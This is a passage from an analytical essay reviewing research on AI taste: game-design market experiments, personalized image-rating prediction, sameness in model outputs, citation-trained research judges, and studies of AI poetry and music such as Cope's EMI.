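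That limits what the experiment can show about choosing, which is the job Paul Graham and Greg Brockman expect people to keep. None of the designers had to choose among finished games. A professional or another AI might well beat the AI's first attempt by picking the best of twenty AI designs, but the experiment tested neither.

The games in this small market also lasted only about a minute, the sums were small, and designers spent minutes on work that might take a studio years. A game that people play for forty hours needs pacing and a world they want to return to, and no designer here could build either. Computer games are also only one kind of product, which coding agents handle well. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to ordinary mid-level creative jobs but are less sure about music and books, where a few stars earn most of the money.

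Other features of the studies' design helped the humans, though. They could test and revise their games, and in the first study they designed for people just like themselves. Anyone who claims that human taste still has an edge in quick commercial work for strangers now needs evidence.

### Telling customers who designed the game

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested for a human premium, the extra money people pay for a work because they believe a human made it. Some customers saw labels saying who had designed each game. Across the studies, customers without labels valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones, and customers with labels valued them 6.0 cents more. The gap between the two groups was well within chance. Customers had noticed the labels, since they recalled them correctly for 92.8% of games, and those without labels couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart.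 Telling customers that the payment would go to the human designer also made no difference.

This result is less decisive than it looks. A back-calculation from the published figures allows for a human premium of about six cents, which would cancel out most of the AI's lead. The label also said that a participant had designed the game with an AI, and AI wrote the code either way, so customers weren't choosing between handmade and machine-made games. The designers were anonymous, so customers couldn't become attached to a particular one.

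The designers valued the work more than the market did. Almost half of the amateurs said they had loved designing their games, and the owners of 71.5% of the designs were willing to pay for a link to keep or share the game.

### Predicting one person's taste

Predicting what a particular person will like is harder than predicting what most people will like. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared AI with people at the harder task. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, and answered 35 questions from an AI interviewer about what they liked. The researchers trained a system for each person on the interview and 255 of the ratings, then had it predict the other 45. Five fellow participants studied the same ratings and a summary of the interview, and made their own predictions.

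The system's predictions were off by about 0.55 points on average. The human predictors had the largest errors in the comparison. They would have done better by ignoring the person and guessing the average of everyone else's ratings. For 22 of the 30 people, the system beat the best of the five human predictors. Humans also tended to err towards their own taste, so someone who loved a photograph usually overestimated how much the other person would like it.

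More than two weeks later, the participants rated the 45 photographs again. The system's predictions had been closer to their original ratings than these new ratings were. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self does.

Some of this is also arithmetic. Suppose each rating is a stable liking plus a random error. A system that predicted the stable liking perfectly would still miss a rating by that random error. Two ratings by the same person each contain their own error, so they differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much. A system can therefore predict a person's first rating better than her second rating does, without any information about her that she lacks. It still has to estimate her stable liking closely, which the human predictors didn't manage to do.

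Most of the system's accuracy came from the ratings. A simpler network trained on each person's ratings, without the interviews, was off by 0.56 points. The interviews helped mainly with the photographs people loved most, where the full system's errors were 21% smaller on average. A shop may therefore need little more than a few hundred of its customers' past choices to predict their taste.

The sample was small and mostly male, and the human predictors were strangers working from a file. A sister or an old friend, whom we would usually ask, might do much better. But most people who are paid to know what a customer will like are also strangers working from a file.

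### Beauty ratings and bodily sensations

An AI system can predict a picture's rating without responding to the picture as a person does. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) also explored this difference in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, a study of interoception, the sense of what is going on inside one's own body. They used the responses of 511 people to 347 photographs and put similar questions to three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

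The models' ratings of beauty in photographs tracked people's well. When people's average rating of a photograph was one point higher, the models' average was 0.97 points higher, though the models' ratings were about 1.3 points higher overall on a nine-point scale. An individual's rating was usually closer to the models' than to another individual's. The models also linked beauty to broadly the same emotions as people did, such as joy and satisfaction, but they linked it to awe and people didn't.

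The more beautiful people found a photograph, the more sensation they reported in the upper abdomen. The models' answers didn't show this link, and in many of the tests they linked greater beauty to less sensation in the hands and feet.

A language model has no abdomen, so it's unclear what its answers referred to. The questions also differed slightly. People clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something, while the models gave numbers for seven body parts. Anthropic had also published training principles that steered its models away from implying that they have a body, so their answers may partly reflect those principles. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might give answers closer to people's simply because they were trained on more text about stomachs.

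A better imitation wouldn't show whether the model had felt anything, so it wouldn't meet Kant's requirement of a first-hand response. But the mismatch did little to make the predictions less accurate. A customer who wants a picture for the hall probably won't ask whether the seller felt anything about it.

### Popularity and quality

In all of these tests, an AI succeeds when it predicts or produces what people like. A critic who thinks the public is wrong about a film would reject that standard. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, raise the same objection to the data engineers use for training. Clicks, shares and viewing time go up when something makes people angry or when a platform promotes it. A model trained on those figures may learn what spreads, which isn't always well made.

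Wu and colleagues at the company Chance AI built a test called TasteBench that uses experts' verdicts as the right answers. A model is given two items, such as posters, brand designs, book covers or software diagrams, and has to pick the better crafted one. Their argument for separating popularity from quality is good, but their first trial doesn't test it, because they didn't compare the experts' verdicts with any popularity figures.

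The trial is more useful for showing how such tests go wrong. Three experts judged 250 pairs and agreed unanimously on 247, so the pairs were probably too easy. The better item nearly always came first in the file, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6%. A program that looked for giveaway words in the file names would have scored 91.2%.

Wu and colleagues shuffled the order before testing five AI models, which scored between 95% and 97%. All five got every question on books, brands and technology right, and 84% to 91% of the visual pairs. Models can evidently tell good work from bad when the difference is obvious to every expert, but so can many people with no special taste.

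TasteBench excludes pairs on which the experts agree too little, since those have no clear answer to mark against. Gallery owners and editors are paid to make exactly those decisions. A harder version that included them would run into Hume's problem of how to recognise a true judge. Until somebody finds a way to mark such decisions, nobody can show whether AI has matched expert taste at its best.

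### Sameness in what AI produces

AI could satisfy everyone's existing taste and still make culture duller by giving everyone much the same thing. The games experiment couldn't detect this, because a customer who enjoys a game for a minute doesn't mind if a thousand others got a similar one.

Jiang and colleagues made the best-known case that AI models produce similar writing. They asked 25 models for 50 metaphors about time each. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group used weaving. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the same Chinese family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

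Jiang and colleagues measured how similar answers were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how close the lists were. Two identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of requests.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those figures overstate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. Such pairs typically score about 0.7 for similarity, and between 20% and 32% of them pass 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers implies.

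Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the metaphors in the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. They found that 90% of responses used a river and only 3% used weaving, along with many rarer comparisons. Among 15 newer models, rivers appeared in 80.5% of responses. These results correct the claim that there were two main ideas, but the dominance of one metaphor may not reassure readers hoping for variety.

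People might be just as repetitive as the models. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study has human answers to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but didn't use them because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) did compare people with a wide range of models, using standard creativity tests. The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did, even after allowing for differences in layout. This is better evidence that the sameness is real, though the models tested are now about two years old.

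Preference training partly explains the sameness of AI writing. If people tend to pick the more typical of two answers, and engineers reward a model for producing what people pick, the model learns to give mostly typical answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews studies which found that models keep their variety while they learn from examples and lose it when they train on preferences. It also describes how the researchers Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

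If training causes the sameness, engineers may be able to correct it with more training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the data they are meant to match, and that further training on examples can correct both too little and too much variety. Image models may be improving too. In *Back to Back with a Copy*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) studied AI imitations of twelve contemporary artists and found more variety in a newer model's work than in an older one's, although the newer model was slightly worse at matching colour and texture.

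Users can also reduce repetition with a one-sentence instruction. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea, the river, fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas showed no statistically significant increase, and the researchers didn't assess the metaphors' quality.

Most users have little reason to seek more varied output, because the first answer is usually good enough. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Sameness may therefore persist even if the technical fixes work, because each writer gains from using AI despite the loss of variety across the collection. That sameness gives an opening to human writers who do something different, but only if readers notice the difference and want it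 enough to look for it.

### Starting a new style

Varying familiar styles is easier than starting a new one. A new style often looks like a mistake to the people who will later admire it. When the Impressionists held their first exhibition in Paris in 1874, a critic used their name as an insult. A reward model trained on the preferences of exhibition-goers that year would probably have given Monet's paintings lower scores because they were blurry, much as HPSv3 did with the photographs.

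That is a weakness of training on past preferences, but engineers don't have to use that method, and they can make AI produce strange pictures quite easily. *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* (2026) describes small image models trained on eighteenth-century works. One stayed close to the originals, while another, which also learned from text, produced abstract shapes quite unlike them. But a faulty printer can also produce unfamiliar pictures, so being different from past work isn't enough to show that a model has a style.

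*From Imitation to Innovation* (2025) proposes consistency, uniqueness and accuracy as criteria for deciding whether AI art has a style of its own that copyright should protect. These may be sensible criteria for a court, but they leave out whether other artists take up the style and the public learns to like it, which is what made Impressionism important. An AI style would have to pass that test too, and it could take decades.

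There is little evidence that AI can start a style, but it is too early to say that it can't. Hardly any human artists start one either. If this is the part of taste that AI never learns, it will give a lasting advantage to a few people in each generation, but not to most of those who now hope to make a living from their taste.

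## Judging which research is worth doing

Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions and recognise important results early. A biology professor uses it when she has a dozen proposals and money for only one. She needs predictive taste to guess which results other biologists will build on. She also needs normative taste to judge which questions are worth studying, since she may think that other biologists are working on the wrong things.

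A researcher gets very little feedback on her choice of projects. Each takes years to show results, a career has room for perhaps a few dozen, and she never learns what the rejected ones would have found. Fashion distorts the feedback she does get, since a dull paper on a popular subject can collect more citations than a good paper on a neglected one. Taste in photographs or one-minute games is much easier to learn, because people can say straight away whether they like them. If any kind of taste is beyond AI, judging which research is worth doing is a likely candidate.

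### Learning from citations

Citations are a long record of which papers scientists have used. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on this record with a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The method treats citations as comparisons that scientists have already made, whereas ordinary preference learning requires people to compare outputs.

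The researchers started with 2.1 million papers published up to the end of 2024 and formed 720,341 pairs. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. Without that matching, a model could have done well just by picking the older paper.

They then trained a language model, Scientific Judge, to read two titles and abstracts and pick the paper with more citations. The model makes several attempts at each pair, writing out its reasoning each time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The training compares each attempt with the others in its group:

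advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one has -0.58. Training makes reasoning with a positive advantage more likely and reasoning with a negative advantage less likely. If six of the eight were right, each right attempt would have an advantage of only +0.58, so a right answer on a hard pair changes the model more than one on an easy pair.

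Finally, they used the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up study. It writes several proposals, the judge compares every pair, and each proposal's reward is the share of the others that it beats.

The larger of the two main judges, built on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, improved on every test:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
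|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

These percentages are more impressive than they look, because a model had to pick the right paper twice, with the order reversed the second time. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score 0%. But the same rule inflates some of the smaller models' gains. The smallest model went from 5.3% to 61.9%, and much of that gain must have come from learning to ignore the order.

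On the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so the specialised judge's lead of about one point could be luck. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%. The main comparisons are all with other models, so they don't show how an experienced scientist would do.

The evidence on proposing ideas is thinner. Scientific Thinker's proposals beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues instead trained it with a judge that had never learned from citations, it still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data. Against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro it won 54.2% on average, but it lost to Gemini more often than not. Those three models also judged which ideas were better, and nobody carried out any of the proposed research.

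### Taste or popularity forecasting

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect over all future years. This makes forecasting popularity a form of taste by definition, whatever the experiments find. They appeal to Hume, who took the joint verdict of good judges as the standard of taste. But Hume counted only qualified judges, while anyone who publishes can cite a paper, and scientists sometimes do so to attack it or to please a likely reviewer.

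The judge's reasoning mixes assessments of merit with predictions of popularity. In one example, it rated a paper on an optimisation algorithm above one on generating training data, partly because good algorithms stay useful while data methods change quickly. A thoughtful researcher might give the same reason. Its reasoning also included "citation momentum", which seems closer to predicting a paper's popularity.

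Two of the tests suggest that the judge learned more than popularity. It got better at predicting reviewers' scores, and conference reviewers normally read a paper before it has had time to become popular. It also improved by 8 to 12 points on pairs matched for author and institution, and on pairs matched for topic, so it wasn't only recognising famous laboratories or fashionable subjects. But it also got better at predicting online attention, which can come from people who never open the paper. The judge was given only titles and abstracts, and a well-written abstract might help a paper on all of these measures.

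Popularity is a poor measure of a paper's value when a field takes a long time to notice it. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A model that perfectly predicted short-term citations would have given his paper a low score. Counting citations over all time would fix this, but nobody can train a model on citations that haven't happened yet, and a paper from 2025 has had very little time to collect any. The purpose of research taste is to recognise work like Mendel's early. Biologists at the time failed to do this too. Carl Nägeli, one of the leading botanists of the day, exchanged letters with Mendel for years and didn't see the importance of his work.

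### Choosing between safety proposals

AI has done much worse when its judgments are compared with experts' opinions instead. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs, and revised them.

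The test has 92 pairs made from 50 of those proposals. In every pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and reported that two scored near chance and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, below it.

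Each pair has two options, so random guessing would score 50% on average. Over 92 pairs, the standard deviation of that score is the square root of (0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of random guessers would score between roughly 40% and 60%. Fable 5's score is at the top edge of that range. If 19 people guessed at random through the whole test, the best of them would typically score about 60% as well.

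The true margin of error is even wider, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, and a model that misjudges one of them can get up to ten pairs wrong. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which hints at some real ability, but the test is too small to confirm it.

A score slightly below 50% is likewise no worse than guessing. A score far below 50% would mean that the model consistently prefers the wrong proposal. Something like this seems to have happened on part of the test. Fable 5 judged 69% of the 74 pairs correctly when the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to pick whichever answered it more directly, although their instructions said not to focus on that. The models' scores on these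 pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues hid the question, so the low scores seem to reflect this habit more than a lack of taste.

The human figure also needs careful interpretation. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time across all the proposals. Some disagreements were substantive, such as whether a technique would work or how much novelty should count, but in 17% of cases someone had simply misread the proposal. Agreement reached 77% only after the researchers had talked, which the models did not get to do, and only on pairs that someone felt sure about.

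The 92 pairs are enough to show that Fable 5 doesn't match confident experts who have talked it over, since a model whose true accuracy was 77% would almost never score as low as 60%. But they are too few to rank the models or to distinguish a model with modest taste from one with none.

### Choosing a problem and solving it

AI does much better once somebody has picked the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI development. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Twenty-four experts attempted the same problems with the same help, and the models were measured against the best human attempt at each problem.

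The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Because the test had only eight problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, which removed most of what makes research taste hard.

In political science, models have improved at designing studies faster than at choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, while almost all leading models released since January 2026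 consistently beat his. But the graders still tended to prefer Snyder's research questions.

This comparison is a little unfair to both sides. Snyder had to make his designs work with real data, whereas a proposal can rely on a perfect natural experiment that turns out not to exist. But his questions came from papers that other scholars had already picked out as important. The human graders also didn't consistently agree on which questions were better, so it isn't clear what a model would have to do to win.

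Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a good research question partly because a human asked it. Their result can't easily support this, since the graders didn't know who had asked each question.

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous case of humans choosing a problem and AI helping to solve it. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 and set aside the proof after a few brief attempts. Over the next century and a half, mathematicians proved many results that would hold if the hypothesis were true, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof. People had therefore recognized the problem's importance long before Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

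Solving a problem also takes some research taste, because finding a proof requires many smaller choices about which intermediate results to try for. But a computer can check the proof those choices lead to, and a bad choice becomes clear when the argument gets stuck, whereas no program can check whether a question was worth asking.

People who use the newest models notice a similar imbalance. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes dividing up safety research along these lines, with AI taking the tasks that have a score anyone can check and people deciding which scores are worth raising.

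### A lasting limit or a gap in training data

One argument for a lasting limit on AI's judgment of research is that more computing power won't reveal what scientists in 2060 will think of papers from 2026. Models can learn from past verdicts, but doing so also teaches them past fashions, and so far they have been poor at predicting where a field will go next. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the published ideas. They often chose the right topics and methods but rarely proposed the concrete plans that researchers went on to pursue. A field can choose badly, so failing to predict its choices isn't always a sign of poor taste.

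AI research ideas also tend to be less varied than human ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that they cover a substantially narrower range of problems and contributions. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. Their research was rigorous but less novel than people's, and they still needed human guidance. If experts can't agree on which questions are good, there may also be no correct answer for a model to learn.

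Models improve when they are given training data, which supports the case for a data gap. Each doubling of the training data raised the accuracy of Tong and colleagues' judges by about the same amount. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a much larger survey of expert opinion than TASTE. The 6,749 scientists surveyed rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, and existing AI judges agreed only weakly with them. A fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and was about as consistent as human peer reviewers.

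The data-gap view would explain Wang's rerun, since a model can become much better at mathematics without seeing any more examples of what safety researchers admire. If a model trained on thousands of these researchers' judgments still scored 50%, that would be evidence against the view, but nobody has reported such a result.

But an AI that imitated scientists better would also copy their biases, just as reward models copy people's biases about pictures. In Evans's survey, scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than about whether it was new.

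The data gap seems to explain the results so far better than slow feedback does. Slow feedback is an obstacle, but it doesn't give humans an edge, because they face it too. Nägeli couldn't know what biologists would think in 1900, and neither could a language model in his place. A professor learns from a few dozen of her own projects and whatever she hears about her colleagues', while a model can learn from millions of papers.

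Cheaper research may also make choosing between questions less important. If a model can run an experiment for a thirtieth of the price, a laboratory can try thirty questions instead of choosing one to fund. This works for questions a computer can answer overnight but not for those that need a ten-year clinical trial, so medical researchers will probably need good taste, whether from people or AI, for longer than computer scientists will.

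An AI model may predict what research on malaria or on prime numbers would yield, but which one a country should fund also depends on what people want the knowledge for, so data alone can't settle it. People could keep making that decision even if AI had better research taste than any scientist. But governments, foundations and companies make most of these decisions, and few scientists now make a living from making them.

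## Whether good art and writing need lived experience

A scientist can ask a good question whatever sort of life she has led, but many people think novelists and composers must have felt things themselves to make work that moves others. If they are right, an AI model could predict everybody's taste in love songs and still be unable to write a good one.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known version of this view in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He thought a computer program might one day write beautiful music, but not soon, because it would first have to make its own way through the world and feel such things as loneliness, longing and grief. Until then, he expected only shallow forgeries. In *Sounds Like Bach*, written about 25 years later, he quotes his earlier verdict that it was "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to think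 a cheap desktop machine might soon turn out new Chopin or Bach.

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni makes a similar claim about writing in Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* (2026). His example is seeing from someone's dimmed eyes that they no longer love you. Nobody's eyes literally dim, but anyone who has known rejection understands the phrase. Mastroianni calls such words a recipe that readers follow to make the feeling from their own memories. A computer has no such memories, so "it can only read the cookbook; it can't taste the meal." He doesn't think more computing power will help.

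The argument has three premises:

1. Living through something gives a person knowledge that no text contains.
2. AI learns from text and other records, and hasn't lived through anything.
3. Readers and listeners can tell when that knowledge is missing, and the work moves them less.

The claim about readers matters as much as the claim about knowledge, which defenders of the argument tend to concentrate on. Even if experience teaches a poet something unique, it gives the poet no advantage with readers who can't tell when a poem lacks it.

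Mastroianni's own recipe comparison illustrates this. If readers supply the ingredients, the recipe only has to work, and someone with no sense of taste can write one that does. He can't taste the sauce and correct it, so he has to ask other people how it came out, which is roughly how engineers train AI on human preferences.

### What Mary learns

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she learns every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in the brain of someone looking at a tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Most people feel that she learns what red looks like only when she sees it.

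Jackson used the story to argue that there are more facts than the physical ones, a conclusion he later gave up. The argument about art depends only on the much weaker claim that no amount of reading could have told Mary what red looks like, and that claim seems right.

The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red, but learns no new fact. Knowing what red looks like would then resemble knowing how to ride a bicycle, which no manual can teach either. Critics answer that someone can have the knowledge without the abilities. A person looking at a particular shade of red knows how it looks, but may be unable to pick it out from similar shades a minute later.

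If Nemirow and Lewis are right, AI has a better chance of writing well about experiences it hasn't had. A writer who lacked a fact that only experience can teach would be stuck, but there is often more than one way to acquire an ability. Lewis allowed that brain surgery could in principle give Mary hers before she had seen any colour. A poet also only needs to write about red in a way that other people respond to, and Mary might do that fairly well from inside the room. She would know that people link red with blood, brake lights and embarrassment, and that they call it warm. She would have more trouble with a comparison nobody had used before, because she couldn't check whether it fitted.

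L. A. Paul applied a similar idea to larger events in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul argues that someone deciding whether to have a first child can read a hundred memoirs and still not know what being a parent will be like for her. Having the child may also change what she cares about. For a writer, that change may matter more than the new knowledge. A parent and a childless friend could know all the same facts about a sleepless night and find different things in it worth writing down.

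But Paul is discussing how people predict their own lives. A novelist has an easier job, since she only has to make an invented parent believable, and novelists often do this without having been parents. Stephen Crane published *The Red Badge of Courage*, about a frightened young soldier in the American Civil War, in 1895. He was born six years after the war ended and had never seen a battle, yet some veterans assumed that he had served. Crane had read soldiers' accounts, and he said that he got his sense of the rage of combat from football. Defenders of lived experience can fairly reply that Crane had at least felt rage himself, whereas a language model has no first-hand experience to draw on.

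In *Art and Its Objects*, the philosopher Richard Wollheim held, like Kant, that a person has to experience a work first-hand to judge its aesthetic value, and that such judgments can barely be passed on to others. This acquaintance principle suggests, as Mary's story does, that descriptions leave something out.

Wollheim's principle gives only limited support to the argument about art, because it requires acquaintance with the painting and doesn't cover the painter's life. A writer can also satisfy it more easily than a painter can. A language model that processes a poem has the whole poem, though whether it experiences the poem depends on whether machines can be conscious. A program that composes from written notes has never heard any music. Beethoven wrote his last string quartets while deaf, but he had decades of hearing to draw on.

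### Other people's experience

A language model has never given birth, fought in a war or divorced, but it has been trained on an enormous number of accounts of these experiences. A woman who has given birth twice knows those two births first-hand, while a model's training covers long labours, quick ones and ones that ended badly, as described by mothers, fathers and midwives. That breadth may be more useful than one vivid memory for inventing a character unlike the author.

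Written accounts of experience have gaps. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten observes that good explainers draw on personal experience that they usually haven't written down. People also leave out whatever they assume everyone knows. Many describe grief in phrases they picked up from other people's descriptions, so a model trained on these accounts may learn the phrases best.

Still, most of what people haven't written down could be written down, and those gaps will shrink as people write more and engineers train models on more sound and video. What red looks like to Mary may stay out of reach, but a poem can't contain that either. Human poets also have only words, so they rely on readers already knowing what red looks like.

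The claim that experience teaches something unique is probably true in a narrow sense. But that doesn't mean a poem by someone without the experience will be worse than one by someone who has it. Readers would have to compare the poems to find out.

### A mazurka by a computer

The first serious challenge to Hofstadter's prediction came from music. According to *A Functional Taxonomy of Music Generation Systems* (2018), the composer David Cope had composer's block in 1981 and began writing a program to model his own style, so that he could request the next note or bar. He called the program Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI) and later used it to imitate other composers.

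EMI cut a composer's pieces into fragments and reassembled them in a new order. Each voice had to move from note to note much as it did in the originals, and each fragment had to sit in a similar place in the overall piece. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which neighbouring shapes have to fit and the picture has to make sense.

In 1995 Hofstadter came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin, composed by the program EMI, and played it on his piano. He knew Chopin's fifty or sixty mazurkas very well. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he says he might not have accepted the piece as a lost work by Chopin, but would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. The piece seemed to express something, and he was shaken that a program that had "never lived a moment of life" had composed it.

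Hofstadter began playing EMI's music in his lectures. When he asked audiences to tell EMI's Bach from real Bach, about two-thirds usually got it right. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory staff took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for the computer's. This shows that trained listeners don't always catch the difference, but the votes covered only a handful of pieces that Hofstadter had picked, so they don't reliably measure how often experts are wrong.

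Hofstadter could think of three explanations, all of which depressed him. Perhaps Chopin was shallower than he had believed, or all music was, or the human mind was. A more cheerful explanation is that EMI built its mazurka out of Chopin's, so the piece could convey whatever feeling Chopin had put into his music even though EMI had none. A collage of old love letters can likewise move people regardless of who assembled it. Language models don't paste fragments together like this, but they too learned from the work of people with lived experience. On this view, moving art does need someone's experience, but that person may be long dead, like Chopin, who died in 1849.

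Hofstadter had made a similar prediction about chess. He had expected any program that became world champion to be as sophisticated as a human being. UCSC, where Cope taught, recalled this view when it announced a symposium on whether computers can compose creatively (UCSC, 1996). Deep Blue, which could do little except play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

In remarks quoted by The Muser's *AI and the music of the mind*, Hofstadter says he is terrified that machines will soon eclipse human beings. He also calls it a deep mistake to treat chatbots as authorities on the world when they have never had an experience outside text. This second objection is about reliability, though, so it doesn't apply to music such as a mazurka.

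### Poems without names

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested whether people can tell AI poetry from human poetry. In their first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in that poet's style. They identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from guessing. Over 16,340 judgments, a difference of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

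In the second experiment, people read five poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and five by ChatGPT in the styles of other poets. They rated each poem on fourteen qualities, including how beautiful, moving and meaningful it was, using seven-point scales. Some saw labels naming an author, while 230 people saw none, according to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), which reanalyses the ratings to study the effect of beliefs about authorship. The AI poems were rated higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

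A score below 50% means readers noticed a difference between the AI and human poems but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery suggest that readers found the AI's simple poems easy to follow and mistook the more difficult human poems for incoherent AI writing. The AI poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, which was already an old model at the time.

Most of the participants were not keen readers of poetry, however, and someone who finds Eliot baffling will find it hard to notice what a chatbot lacks. A reader commenting on Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* pointed out a precedent from the 1920s, when the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the authors' names. The students tended to prefer the mediocre poems and dismiss the difficult ones.

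Max Read, who writes the newsletter, doubts that such tests measure preference at all. He thinks readers guess from the style which text a person wrote, then prefer that one. If he is right, preferences will change as people learn to recognise AI's habits. Dashes already arouse suspicion on social media, and Read wonders how soon readers will prefer run-on sentences.

More experienced readers don't always do better. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a test with 32 humanities students and 18 graduates. Each judged six poems, three by established poets and three by Naomi Efron, an AI poet that the researchers had developed through a workshop. The readers labelled 54% of the human poems as human, and 52% of the AI poems. With only 150 judgments of each kind of poem, the true gap could be from about 13 points in the human poets' favour to 9 points in the AI's. So the readers may have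 had some ability to tell the poems apart, but not much.

### AI against trained writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used expert readers as well as skilled human competitors. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Annie Ernaux. For each passage, the writers received twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

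Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without labels, and chose the better-written one. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates from an online panel.

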